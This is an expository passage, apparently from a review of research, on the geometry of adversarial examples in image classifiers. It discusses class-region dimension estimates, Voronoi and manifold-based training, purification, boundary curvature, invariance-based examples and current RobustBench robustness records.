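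FGSM can also miss a nearby boundary, especially in networks trained for so long that their gradients almost vanish. Missed points make the layer seem thinner, and Burfitt and colleagues expected this to slow the growth of the estimates at larger ε. Near the MNIST training images, however, the estimates at first grew faster than linearly with ε. Burfitt and colleagues attributed this to curvature, whose effect weakened as they increased the dropout rate.

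## How much of input space a classifier assigns to each class

A network labels every point of the input space, including the vast majority that a person would not recognize as anything. Salvatore and colleagues found that the inputs that a standard network confidently labels "cat" vary in almost every direction of this space, while photographs of cats vary in only a few. They proposed that adversarial examples arise from this mismatch.

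### Sampling a class region

They call the region a perceptual manifold. For a class c, it is the set of valid images to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 of belonging to c:

PM(c) = { x in [0, 1]ᵈ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

They sampled it by gradient ascent:

1. Start from noise, with every colour value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Take a step along the gradient of log p(c | x), which raises the probability of class c.
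3. Clip the colour values to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat until the probability exceeds 0.9, and keep that image.

The search stops at the first image above the threshold, so the samples lie near the region's edge. For some robust networks, the search succeeded only with added noise or momentum, and it failed for two combinations of network and class. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks with masked gradients, which would have made sampling much slower.

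### Two estimates of dimension

The participation ratio measures how evenly a set of samples varies across directions. Let λ₁ to λ_d be the variances of the samples along their principal directions, which are perpendicular to one another. The ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

If ten directions each have a variance of 1 and the rest have none, the ratio is 10²/10 = 10. Adding an eleventh direction with a variance of 10 lowers the ratio to 20²/110, or about 3.6, because that direction alone accounts for half the total variance.

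The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates dimension using only local distances. For each sample, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. When samples evenly fill a k-dimensional surface, the number within a distance r of a given sample grows like rᵏ, and the ratio exceeds t with probability t⁻ᵏ. The median ratio is then 2^(1/k), which is 1.41 for k = 2 and 1.035 for k = 20. The method finds the k that best fits the observed ratios. For the class regions, its estimates were still rising after a million samples, so they are lower bounds.

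### Standard networks and CLIP

Salvatore and colleagues applied both estimates to a standard CIFAR-10 network. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they used only the participation ratio and lowered the threshold to 0.8. They also tested CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP turns an image and a text into vectors and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them. Its region for a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" consists of the images whose cosine with the prompt is at least 0.6.

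| Network | d | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, photographs | Nearest-neighbour estimate, network | Nearest-neighbour estimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 3,060 | 10 | at least 500 | 20 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 images | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, 224 × 224 images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | 20 | at least 3,450 | 45 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | 20 | – | – |

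They call the gap "exponential misalignment". Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so in their view networks confidently place exponentially many images in a class when people would not.

As a control, they gave CLIP a string of random letters as a prompt. The dimension estimates were statistically indistinguishable from those for real descriptions, and the samples looked like noise in both cases, so the high dimension does not depend on the meaning of the prompt. The threshold also complicates the comparison with photographs, because it excludes ordinary photographs of cats from CLIP's region for "cat". Photographs that match a simple prompt typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with it, and white noise has about 0.25.

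Earlier work used evolutionary search to create unrecognisable images that a network labelled with high confidence. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) cites this work and adds an attempt to measure how widespread such images are and to relate this to robustness.

### Eighteen networks compared

If large class regions cause adversarial examples, more robust networks should have regions of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracies, and among robust ImageNet networks. None of the CIFAR-10 networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension. Even the most robust had an average participation ratio of about 250 and a nearest-neighbour dimension estimate of about 150.

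Samples from most regions looked like noise. In a network with 43.2% robust accuracy, the regions' participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and no samples were recognisable. A network with 60.0% robust accuracy produced recognisable dogs and horses, from regions with ratios of 307 and 289. A network with 71.1% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, from regions with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. On ImageNet, samples from the lower-dimensional regions showed textures and parts of objects.

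Although the robust networks' samples had a lower dimension, their main directions of variation were only slightly closer to those of photographs than chance would produce. In photographs, broad patterns of light and dark are much stronger than fine detail, whereas white noise is equally strong at every scale. Samples from standard networks resembled white noise in this respect, and those from robust networks were partway between white noise and photographs.

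In these searches, the average squared ℓ2 distance from the starting noise to the sample was about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension, and it fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Searches that started from photographs of other classes gave slightly shorter distances to the "truck" region, which closely tracked the distances from noise.

These distances are upper bounds, and the largest are probably loose. A typical CIFAR-10 photograph is at a squared distance of only about 450 from random noise. If a robust network assigns even one typical photograph to its class with a probability above 0.9, that photograph is in the region and is closer to the noise than the point the search found.

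### The ellipsoid model

To explain why dimension might affect distance, Salvatore and colleagues modelled a class region as a filled k-dimensional ellipsoid in d-dimensional space, centred at a random point c of the unit cube. Let x be another random point of the cube. Each coordinate of x and of c has a variance of 1/12, so each coordinate of x − c has a variance of 1/6.

The ellipsoid has no extent in the d − k directions perpendicular to it. These contribute (d − k)/6 to the expected squared distance. Within the k directions of the ellipsoid, x is about √(k/6) from the centre, and only the part of this beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. If R is the root mean square of the semi-axes (the distances from the centre to the surface along each axis), then

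expected squared distance ≈ (d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²

For CIFAR-10, the paper uses semi-axes drawn evenly between 6 and 30, which gives R ≈ 19.3. At k = 20, the second term is zero and the first is 3,052/6, or about 509. At k = 3,072, the first term is zero and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, but the paper reports about 50. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which ignores how far a random point sticks out along the short axes. Calculating the distance with unequal axes gives about 52, so the reported value appears to be right and the formula too low.

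| Dimension of the ellipsoid, k | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 509 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 470 | 21.7 |
| 1,500 | 262 | 16.2 |
| 3,072 | 52 | 7.2 |

The model reproduces the trend but not the scale of adversarial examples. The shortest perturbations that He and colleagues found for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average length of 0.18. A distance of 7.2 is about 40 times that, and it also exceeds the longest ℓ2 perturbation possible at ε = 8/255, which is about 1.7.

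The model fits the robust networks no better. In the model, lowering the dimension from 250 to 20 increases the distance by only 4%, so a network with dimension 250 should be nearly as robust as one whose dimension matched that of photographs exactly. Real networks with dimension of about 250 still misclassify more than a quarter of test images under attack, so something other than dimension must account for most of those failures.

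### Dimension and volume

A network's probabilities change continuously with the input, so every non-empty perceptual manifold has some volume, like the regions of error discussed earlier. Its true dimension is therefore d, whether the network is robust or standard. The two estimates measure how the samples spread, and that spread can differ between regions of the same true dimension.

The images that people would call a cat also form a set of full dimension, because a photograph of a cat with a little noise added still shows a cat. Salvatore and colleagues compared the networks' regions with samples of clean photographs, which are only a small part of that set. By a rough calculation, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 to every colour value would raise the participation ratio of a CIFAR-10 class from 10 to about 27. That is still far below 3,060, but the nearest-neighbour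 estimate could rise much more because it depends on small distances.

Neither estimate measures volume. Shrinking a set of samples a thousandfold towards its centre leaves both estimates unchanged, but in 3,072 dimensions it divides the region's volume by 10^9,216. No image can have a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the ten classes' regions do not overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the cube. Salvatore and colleagues describe a region with a dimension of 3,060 as filling nearly all of image space, which cannot be true of all ten classes at once.

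The ellipsoid model has the same problem. Its semi-axes were chosen to match an estimate of the standard network's region, but at full dimension the ellipsoid has about 10²⁷⁵ times the volume of the cube that contains every valid image. An ellipsoid fitted to the spread of some samples can be far larger than the region they came from.

Volume would give a firmer argument about distance from noise. By the isoperimetric reasoning described earlier, at least half of all random images are within 1.9 of any region that fills even a millionth of the cube. This guarantee doesn't extend to photographs, which are a tiny and unusual part of the cube.

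In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reduced the same photographs to several resolutions and found that the share of input space a class occupies shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. Adversarial examples nevertheless became easier to construct. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and the difference narrowed at higher resolutions. This supports the claim that an ordinary image is close to the regions of many classes. The researchers left open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry or the architecture of the networks.

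### What the starting noise contributes

The samples began as random noise, which varies equally in every direction. If gradient ascent reaches the threshold after only a tiny change, the samples are still almost the same noise, and their participation ratio will be close to d whatever the shape of the rest of the region.

The standard network's results fit this explanation almost exactly. A finite sample slightly lowers the estimated participation ratio, so a million CIFAR-sized images of pure noise would give about 3,063, and the measured value was 3,060. For ImageNet-sized noise images the estimate would be about 131,000, and the measured value for the ResNet-50's region was just over 130,000. The nearest-neighbour estimate for a million CIFAR-sized noise images would be between 450 and 500, also close to the reported value.

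Starting from different images could give a very different result. Images of a single plain colour vary in only three directions, one for each colour channel. If small changes also moved these images into the "cat" region, the resulting samples would have a participation ratio of about 3. Sampling uniformly from the whole region would avoid this dependence on the starting images, but nobody has an efficient way to do it.

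The procedure therefore partly creates the link between dimension and distance. When a network is easy to fool, the search changes the noise very little, so the distance is short and the samples keep the high dimension of noise. For a network that is hard to fool, the search must replace much of the noise with structure, which increases the distance and lowers the participation ratio. The measurements do show that a standard network has a confident region for each class very close to typical noise. On this reading, though, the high dimension results from the network's sensitivity, so it cannot explain that sensitivity.

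Another complication is that the fixed threshold of 0.9 is stricter for robust networks than for standard ones. Standard networks often give correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs a probability of at least 0.95, but robust networks typically give them only 0.6 to 0.7. For a robust network, the search therefore has to change the noise further, until the image receives a higher probability than most photographs do.

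Confidence can also change without any change in robustness. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by ten preserves their order, so every label and the decision boundary stay the same. But the network becomes more confident almost everywhere, so gradient ascent reaches the threshold sooner. Its measured dimension could rise even though its robust accuracy would not fall. Setting the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence on photographs would make the comparison fairer.

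### A robust classifier can have large regions

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust until their class regions are about as low-dimensional as those of people. Geometry alone doesn't require this, because the decision axis, the most robust boundary possible, divides the whole input space among the classes. Its class regions therefore have the same dimension as the input space.

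Suppose a classifier labels images dark or bright according to whether their average colour value is below or above 0.5. Each class occupies half of the cube, and points sampled uniformly from either half have a participation ratio of almost 3,072. If the dark photographs average 0.25 and the bright ones 0.75, an attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.25 × √3,072, or about 13.9, to change a label. Random noise averages almost exactly 0.5, so it is typically within about 0.3 of the boundary. The photographs are therefore safe from small perturbations, even though both regions have nearly the highest possible dimension and are very close to noise.

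Trained networks don't behave like this classifier, since Salvatore and colleagues found that the networks' distances from photographs and from noise rose and fell together. The example shows that robustness depends on where a region's boundary lies relative to the photographs, and the region's dimension does not determine that. Low-dimensional regions may matter more for making a network reject meaningless images instead of confidently labelling them.

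### The opposite trend in an earlier study

Two of the three researchers had already measured class regions by another method in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022). They and their coauthors started from a training image outside the target class and searched for that class only within a random m-dimensional subspace through the image, with no limit on distance. They increased m until the search could reliably reach a 50% probability for the target class.

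The method relies on the fact that randomly placed flat surfaces of dimensions m and k in a d-dimensional space generally meet if m + k is at least d. In three dimensions, for example, a line usually meets a plane but misses another line. If the smallest subspace that reliably reaches a region has dimension m, the region's effective dimension is therefore d − m. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, whose input space has 3,072 dimensions, subspaces of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach every class, so each class's region had an effective dimension above 3,000.

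This agrees with the later figure for standard networks, but the relation with robustness was the opposite. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were more accurate under Gaussian noise and under a standard set of 15 image corruptions. Larger training sets and wider networks raised the dimension. Training on random labels, which leaves a network unable to generalise, lowered it.

The two results can both be correct. Fort and colleagues measured robustness to noise and corruptions in networks without adversarial training, while the later comparison concerned adversarial attacks. Their search also had no distance limit, so it measured whether a region was reachable, not how close it was. Still, low dimension cannot be a general sign of a well-behaved network if random labels produce it too. Averaging the probabilities of several networks also lowered the dimension while improving accuracy,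 perhaps because most of the networks must assign an image to the same class at once.

The 2022 paper also gives a participation ratio of 260 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, while the later paper gives about 10. The lower figure is more plausible, because the appendix that gives 260 also reports that 98 directions contain 90% of a class's variance, which limits the participation ratio to at most 98/0.9², or about 121. The figure of 260 must therefore come from a different calculation or an error. If it were right, the most robust networks would already match photographs on this measure.

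A correlation across 18 networks does not show that lower-dimensional class regions make a network robust. Adversarial training could produce both by making a network ignore small changes that do not resemble any class. Lowering the dimension of a network's internal representations, by contrast, could make it easier to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) attributes attacks to interference between features that share internal directions, and compressing the representations forces more features to share them. A more direct test would be to lower the dimension of a network's class regions without adversarial training and then measure its robust accuracy.

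## What the geometry demands of a robust classifier

A classifier is robust if its decision boundary stays outside the ε-tube around every class. Researchers have pursued this by changing where they search for errors during training, what the training images contain, how inputs are processed before classification, and how sharply the boundary bends. Two further questions are how large a network has to be and how large ε should be.

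### Training throughout the tube

Ordinary adversarial training corrects errors only within a fixed distance of a training image, so it never visits the parts of the tube that lie between those balls. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell let the attacker move anywhere in the image's Voronoi cell instead:

min over θ of E[ max over x̂ in Vor(x) of L(θ, x̂, y) ]

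The cells fill the whole space without overlapping. They are larger where other classes are farther away, so nobody has to choose ε.

In the ℓ2 norm a cell is convex, and one could project each PGD step back onto it. Cells in other norms may not be convex, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used a simpler search:

1. Find the ten nearest training images in each of the other classes, which makes 90 images for a ten-class dataset.
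2. Starting from x, take a step along the gradient that raises the loss.
3. If the new point is still closer to x than to all 90 images, accept the step and take another.
4. Otherwise stop, and train on the last accepted point.

The search ignores the other training images of x's class, so it can leave x's cell and enter theirs. This is harmless because any point closer to x than to every image of another class has a nearest neighbour with the correct label. In effect, the method trains a network to reproduce the labels of a nearest-neighbour classifier.

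The table gives accuracy averaged over all perturbation sizes tested, counting the more successful of FGSM and BIM at each size.

| Dataset | PGD training | Voronoi training |
|---|---|---|
| PLANES, codimension 10 | 94% | 99% |
| PLANES, codimension 500 | 87% | 92% |
| MNIST | 67% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29% | 29% |

On MNIST, the Voronoi-trained network was about as accurate as the one from Mądry and colleagues up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used to train Mądry's network. At ε = 0.4, the Voronoi-trained network was still 76.3% accurate, while Mądry's was 2.6% accurate. A third network, trained with ordinary adversarial training at ε = 0.4, averaged 76% after 150 epochs, but it did worse than both others below ε = 0.3 and failed abruptly above ε = 0.4.

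The MNIST gain needs a stronger test than FGSM and BIM, which both follow gradients. The dispute over "overfitting" had already shown that attacks relying on gradients can miss adversarial examples on adversarially trained MNIST networks. An ε of 0.4 also exceeds 0.369, which is half the smallest distance between MNIST classes that Yang and colleagues measured, so some of the tubes overlap.

The tie on CIFAR-10 is easier to explain. The cells depend on pixel distances between images, which are a poor guide to what a photograph shows. Even the closest CIFAR-10 classes allow ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.106, so the search can reach over three times the usual ε. The resulting network was more robust to large perturbations but less accurate on unaltered images.

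### Removing small-scale features from the training images

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*, Li, Cheng and colleagues changed the training images but not the training procedure. They use "gradient leaking" to mean that the loss gradient points mostly off the data manifold. They approximated the manifold of CIFAR-10 images by the k directions in which the images vary most, and measured the share α of the gradient's squared length that lies in those directions.

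The first 300 directions contain 96.85% of the variance in the images, but only 4.0% of the gradient's squared length in a DenseNet and 5.6% in a Wide-ResNet (two standard deep networks). The share for a random direction would be 9.8%, so these gradients lie less along the main directions of the data than chance would predict. With 800 directions, the shares are 27% and 35%, compared with 26% for a random direction. On ImageNet, by contrast, the first 400 directions contain 1.1% to 2.1% of the gradient's squared length in four ordinary networks, at least four times the share for a random direction.

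In both CIFAR-10 networks, the share in the main directions peaked after the first epoch and then fell. Mickisch and colleagues saw the same pattern in the distance to the boundary. Li and colleagues think networks first learn from large-scale patterns and later find small-scale features, such as textures, that also predict the label.

Their method removes those features from the training data:

1. Project every training image onto the first k directions, which flattens the data manifold.
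2. In each of the next ten directions, add random noise with ten times the standard deviation of the original data.
3. Train as usual, and classify test images without any such processing.

The noise carries no information about the class, so a network that responds to those directions makes more errors in training. The table gives the error rate on unaltered images and the average ℓ2 length of the shortest perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness.

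| Training | DenseNet, error | DenseNet, distance | Wide-ResNet, error | Wide-ResNet, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 0.090 | 9.1% | 0.113 |
| Projection, k = 800 | 7.0% | 0.160 | 9.7% | 0.193 |
| Projection and noise, k = 800 | 8.8% | 0.208 | 10.5% | 0.251 |
| Projection and noise, k = 300 | 16.5% | 0.308 | 19.1% | 0.320 |
| TRADES | 21.2% | 0.664 | 19.4% | 0.725 |

With k = 800, the method more than doubled the distance to the decision boundary and added at most 2.9 percentage points to the error rate, which is a good result for such an easy change. The tradeoff was much worse with k = 300. The Wide-ResNet made nearly as many errors as with TRADES, but its boundary was less than half as far away.

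If this approach removed all of the off-manifold part of the gradient and changed nothing else, the gradient would shrink to √α times its length, and a flat boundary would be 1/√α times as far away. For the DenseNet, where α is 4.0%, the distance would grow by a factor of 5. The best result in the table is a factor of 3.4, while TRADES achieved 7.4. Adversarial training must therefore also improve robustness along the manifold, which Li and colleagues acknowledge their method doesn't address.

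They also combined the projection with a loss that pulls the internal features of each class towards a fixed centre. Under 50-step PGD with ε = 8/255, this raised accuracy from 9.2% to 29.2%, compared with 48.9% for ordinary adversarial training. The combined method was more accurate than adversarial training on unaltered images (87.9% compared with 84.0%). The 29.2% may still overstate its robustness, because accuracy was 43.9% after ten attack steps and fell to 29.2% after 50. The extra steps changed the accuracy of adversarial training by less than two points.

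### Returning inputs to the manifold

Purification moves each input back to the data manifold before classifying it. If the projection were perfect and ε were below the reach of the decision axis, ordinary accuracy would be enough for robustness, because the point of the manifold nearest to a perturbed input would belong to the correct class.

Defense-GAN, an early version of this idea, uses an image generator trained on unaltered images. It searches for the generator's output closest to the input and classifies that output instead. Li and colleagues point out that its developers tested it only on MNIST and it relied partly on misleading gradients.

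Diffusion purification replaces the search with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The defence adds noise to the input, uses the model to remove it in many small steps, and classifies the result. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an ℓ2 length of about 5.5, three times the length of the longest perturbation at ε = 8/255, so it largely masks the attack. Stronger noise masks larger perturbations but also erases details that distinguish classes.

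Such a defence is hard to test fairly. The purifier and classifier act as one system, so a proper attack has to average over the random noise and compute gradients through every denoising step. Under attacks that do this, diffusion purification makes many errors that simpler tests missed, and its robust accuracy has proved much lower than first claimed.

Learned projections are also far less exact than the geometric argument requires. The reconstruction errors of Shamir and colleagues' autoencoders showed that a purifier can change an image far more than the attacker did. The combined system of purifier and classifier also has its own decision boundary in the input space, which can pass close to ordinary photographs.

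### Flattening the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who found that adversarial training reduces the curvature of the loss, also tried to reduce it directly. Their regulariser adds a penalty of the form

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂²

where h is a small step and z is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient, the direction that FGSM uses. If the loss were linear, the gradient would be the same at both points and the penalty would be zero. The direction matters because these boundaries bend sharply in only a few directions, and a penalty along random ones would mostly miss them. The method needs only one extra gradient for the comparison, whereas PGD training needs one for every attack step. The resulting networks approached the robustness of adversarially trained ones.

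Flattening the loss raises the lower bound on r* from the same work only until the curvature is gone. After that, the bound can improve only if the gradient shrinks or the loss has to rise further before the label changes. A small gradient close to the data can also keep attacks from finding errors, so a low curvature penalty doesn't prove that the boundary has moved away from the data.

A flat boundary also could not separate the classes in many datasets. If one class surrounds another, the boundary between them has to enclose the inner class, and the best possible boundary follows the curves of the data.

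### Enough flat pieces

A ReLU network divides the input space into convex regions and is linear within each one. Its decision boundary therefore consists of flat pieces, at most one per region apart from exceptional cases. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell asked how many pieces a robust boundary needs.

Take two concentric circles in the plane, with radii 1 and 3 and one class on each. A boundary that resists perturbations up to ε has to stay in the ring between radii 1 + ε and 3 − ε. The longest straight segment in that ring touches the inner edge at its midpoint and the outer edge at both ends. The circles' centre, the segment's midpoint and one of its ends form a right triangle, so half the segment spans an angle of arccos((1 + ε)/(3 − ε)) as seen from the centre. Since the boundary has to go all the way round, it needs at least

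π / arccos( (1 + ε)/(3 − ε) )

segments. At ε = 0 this is 2.6, so a triangle is enough. At ε = 0.9 it is 7.1, which requires eight segments, and at ε = 0.99 it is 22.3, which requires 23. The count grows without limit as ε approaches 1, the reach of the decision axis, roughly in proportion to 1/√(1 − ε).

All of these numbers are small for a real network. A hidden layer of 100 units can divide a plane into as many as 5,051 regions. The networks that lost robustness on CIRCLES as the codimension grew had a layer of that size, so a lack of flat pieces does not explain the loss.

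For spheres in d dimensions, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with d. Let R be the radius of the sphere midway between the classes, and let τ be the reach minus ε, the distance by which the boundary may deviate from that sphere. The boundary has at least the surface area of a sphere of radius R − τ. By the same right triangle, each flat piece fits inside a (d − 1)-dimensional ball of radius √(4τR). Dividing the first area by the second gives a lower bound on the number of linear regions:

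2√π · Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2) · ( (R − τ)² / (4τR) )^((d−1)/2)

The theorem as printed has R/(4τ) in the last bracket, which is slightly too strong because the proof uses R where it should use R − τ.

The bound grows exponentially only if the bracket is greater than 1. For radii of 1 and 3, this requires ε to be above about 0.66. Below that, the ball containing each flat piece has a larger radius than the inner sphere, and comparing areas is too crude to give a meaningful bound. The theorem is therefore useful only when the required margin is close to the maximum.

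This limit comes from the method of proof, and the angle argument gives a stronger result for spheres too. Seen from the centre, each flat piece covers at most a cap of angular radius arccos((1 + ε)/(3 − ε)). In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's area is close to 90° from any given direction, so even a wide cap contains a tiny share of it. The table compares the resulting minimum numbers of pieces for radii of 1 and 3.

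| ε | Two circles | Spheres, d = 100, area argument | Spheres, d = 100, angle argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | no useful bound | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | no useful bound | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.9 | 8 | 6 × 10³³ | 10³⁸ |
| 0.99 | 23 | 2 × 10⁸⁵ | 5 × 10⁸⁵ |

Separating the spheres at all thus takes thousands of pieces in 100 dimensions, and each increase in robustness multiplies the number enormously.

But the number of regions is a poor measure of a network's size. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, so u units can produce up to 2ᵘ regions. The largest number in the table therefore rules out only networks with fewer than 285 units, and in general the required number of units grows in proportion to d, not exponentially. Other kinds of network need no flat pieces. For example, a linear classifier can separate the spheres perfectly if it receives the squared length of the input as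 an extra coordinate.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell concluded that robustness requires larger ReLU networks. Their theorem proves this for spheres but doesn't show that the networks in use are too small. The better evidence is the empirical finding that larger networks tend to become more robust under adversarial training.

### A radius that fits the classes

All these methods try to keep the label constant over a larger region, but that region can be too large. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied "invariance-based" adversarial examples, which are inputs whose true class has changed while the network's label has not. A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust in the usual sense, but its label stays the same even when the true class changes.

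A nearly perfect classifier can still give the same output after a perturbation changes a point's true class. The dataset from Gilmer and colleagues consists of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier that measures only the length of the first 490 coordinates labels almost every random point correctly. But an attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and stretch its other ten coordinates until it lies on the outer sphere, without changing the classifier's output. For a typical point, this takes a perturbation of length 0.70.

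Jacobsen and colleagues built an attack for MNIST that needs no access to any network. It matches a test digit to a similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. The ℓ∞ version moves each pixel by up to 0.3 towards that image. The ℓ0 version, which limits only the number of altered pixels, copies just the clusters needed to change the digit, about 26 pixels on average.

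Forty people labelled the new images. The label differed from the original image's in 55% of cases for the ℓ0 attack and 21% for the ℓ∞ attack. The next table shows how often each network agreed with people on the images whose label changed.

| Network | ℓ0 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54% | 0% |
| ABS | 58% | 0% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 56% | 0% |
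| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 | 27% | 5% |
| Defence against ℓ0 attacks | 38% | 0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that robust networks are more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. The ℓ0 results support this for the last two networks in the table, but ABS and the ℓ∞-trained network did slightly better than the undefended one. In the ℓ∞ column, the undefended network was wrong every time, so robust training could not have raised the error rate. The percentages also come from only about 55 and 21 images.

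If perturbations within ε = 0.3 can change the class that people assign to 21% of digits, a classifier that agreed with people on every image would have a robust accuracy of at most 79% at that ε. Schott and colleagues measured 88% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. If a change counts only when at least 70% of the people who saw the image agree on a new label, 14% of the digits changed, and the limit is 86%. Neither limit is precise, because only 100 images were tested. Still, a higher score at this perturbation size is not clearly better, and some of the 76.3% that Voronoi training achieved at ε = 0.4 may come from digits that the network should have relabelled.

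No single radius works for photographs either. Jacobsen and colleagues show an ImageNet picture of a tennis ball beside a strawberry. A barely visible perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 24.3, while removing the ball takes a change of only 23.2. A network whose output stays the same under every change of length 24.3 or less would also give the same output with the ball removed.

### Current records

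Bunzel compiled the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026. The table lists the most robust network in each of its four categories, along with the accuracy of the best standard network on the same dataset. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset and perturbation size | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
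| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so it may be missing later progress.

All four records belong to *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that modifies a network after adversarial training. Where an internal feature is close to its average value, MeanSparse replaces it with the average, so small changes to that feature have no effect. This replacement could also hide useful gradients from an attack, so the paper introduces a version of PGD that accounts for it and tests this version on a small CIFAR-10 network. This attack found more errors than ordinary PGD, but a substantial part of MeanSparse's robustness gain remained.

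Most of the recent progress on CIFAR-10 came from more data and larger networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and fitted their loss under attack to

A/Pᵃ + B/nᵇ + E

where P is the number of parameters, n the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. More realistic synthetic images reduced E. Guided by this formula, the researchers matched the previous best method with 20% less training computation. Their best network, trained on 300 million images with over 10²¹ operations, reached 74% robust accuracy, about three points above the earlier record.

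The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfectly realistic training images. In a small study, the researchers estimated that people also score about 90% on images perturbed by AutoAttack, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer match their original labels. Reaching that level with the same methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. This is up to a billion times the computation used for the 74% result. An extrapolation over so many orders of magnitude can't be precise, but it suggests that larger training runs alone won't be enough.

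On these figures, invalid images may account for about 10 of the 25 percentage points that the best CIFAR-10 network still loses, leaving a gap of about 15 points to human performance. The real gap may be different because the attack followed the network's gradients. Nobody can attack a person this way, so people were tested on perturbations designed to fool a network.

Robust accuracy also captures only part of the difference between networks and people. Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks confidently accept a far wider variety of images than people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared networks with people on images that lie between two classes. The study used an image generator and four adversarially trained ImageNet networks to produce 1,008 images, each of which two of the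 networks classified differently. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes.

On pictures made to make the networks disagree with each other, the networks agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. The networks' average had to be about 50%, however, because whenever two networks disagree on a choice between two classes, exactly one of them agrees with the person. One network could still have agreed with people consistently more often than the others, but none did, even though the four networks' robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

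Seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures give a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on everyday images, because pictures chosen to make robust networks disagree are harder for such networks than ordinary photographs.
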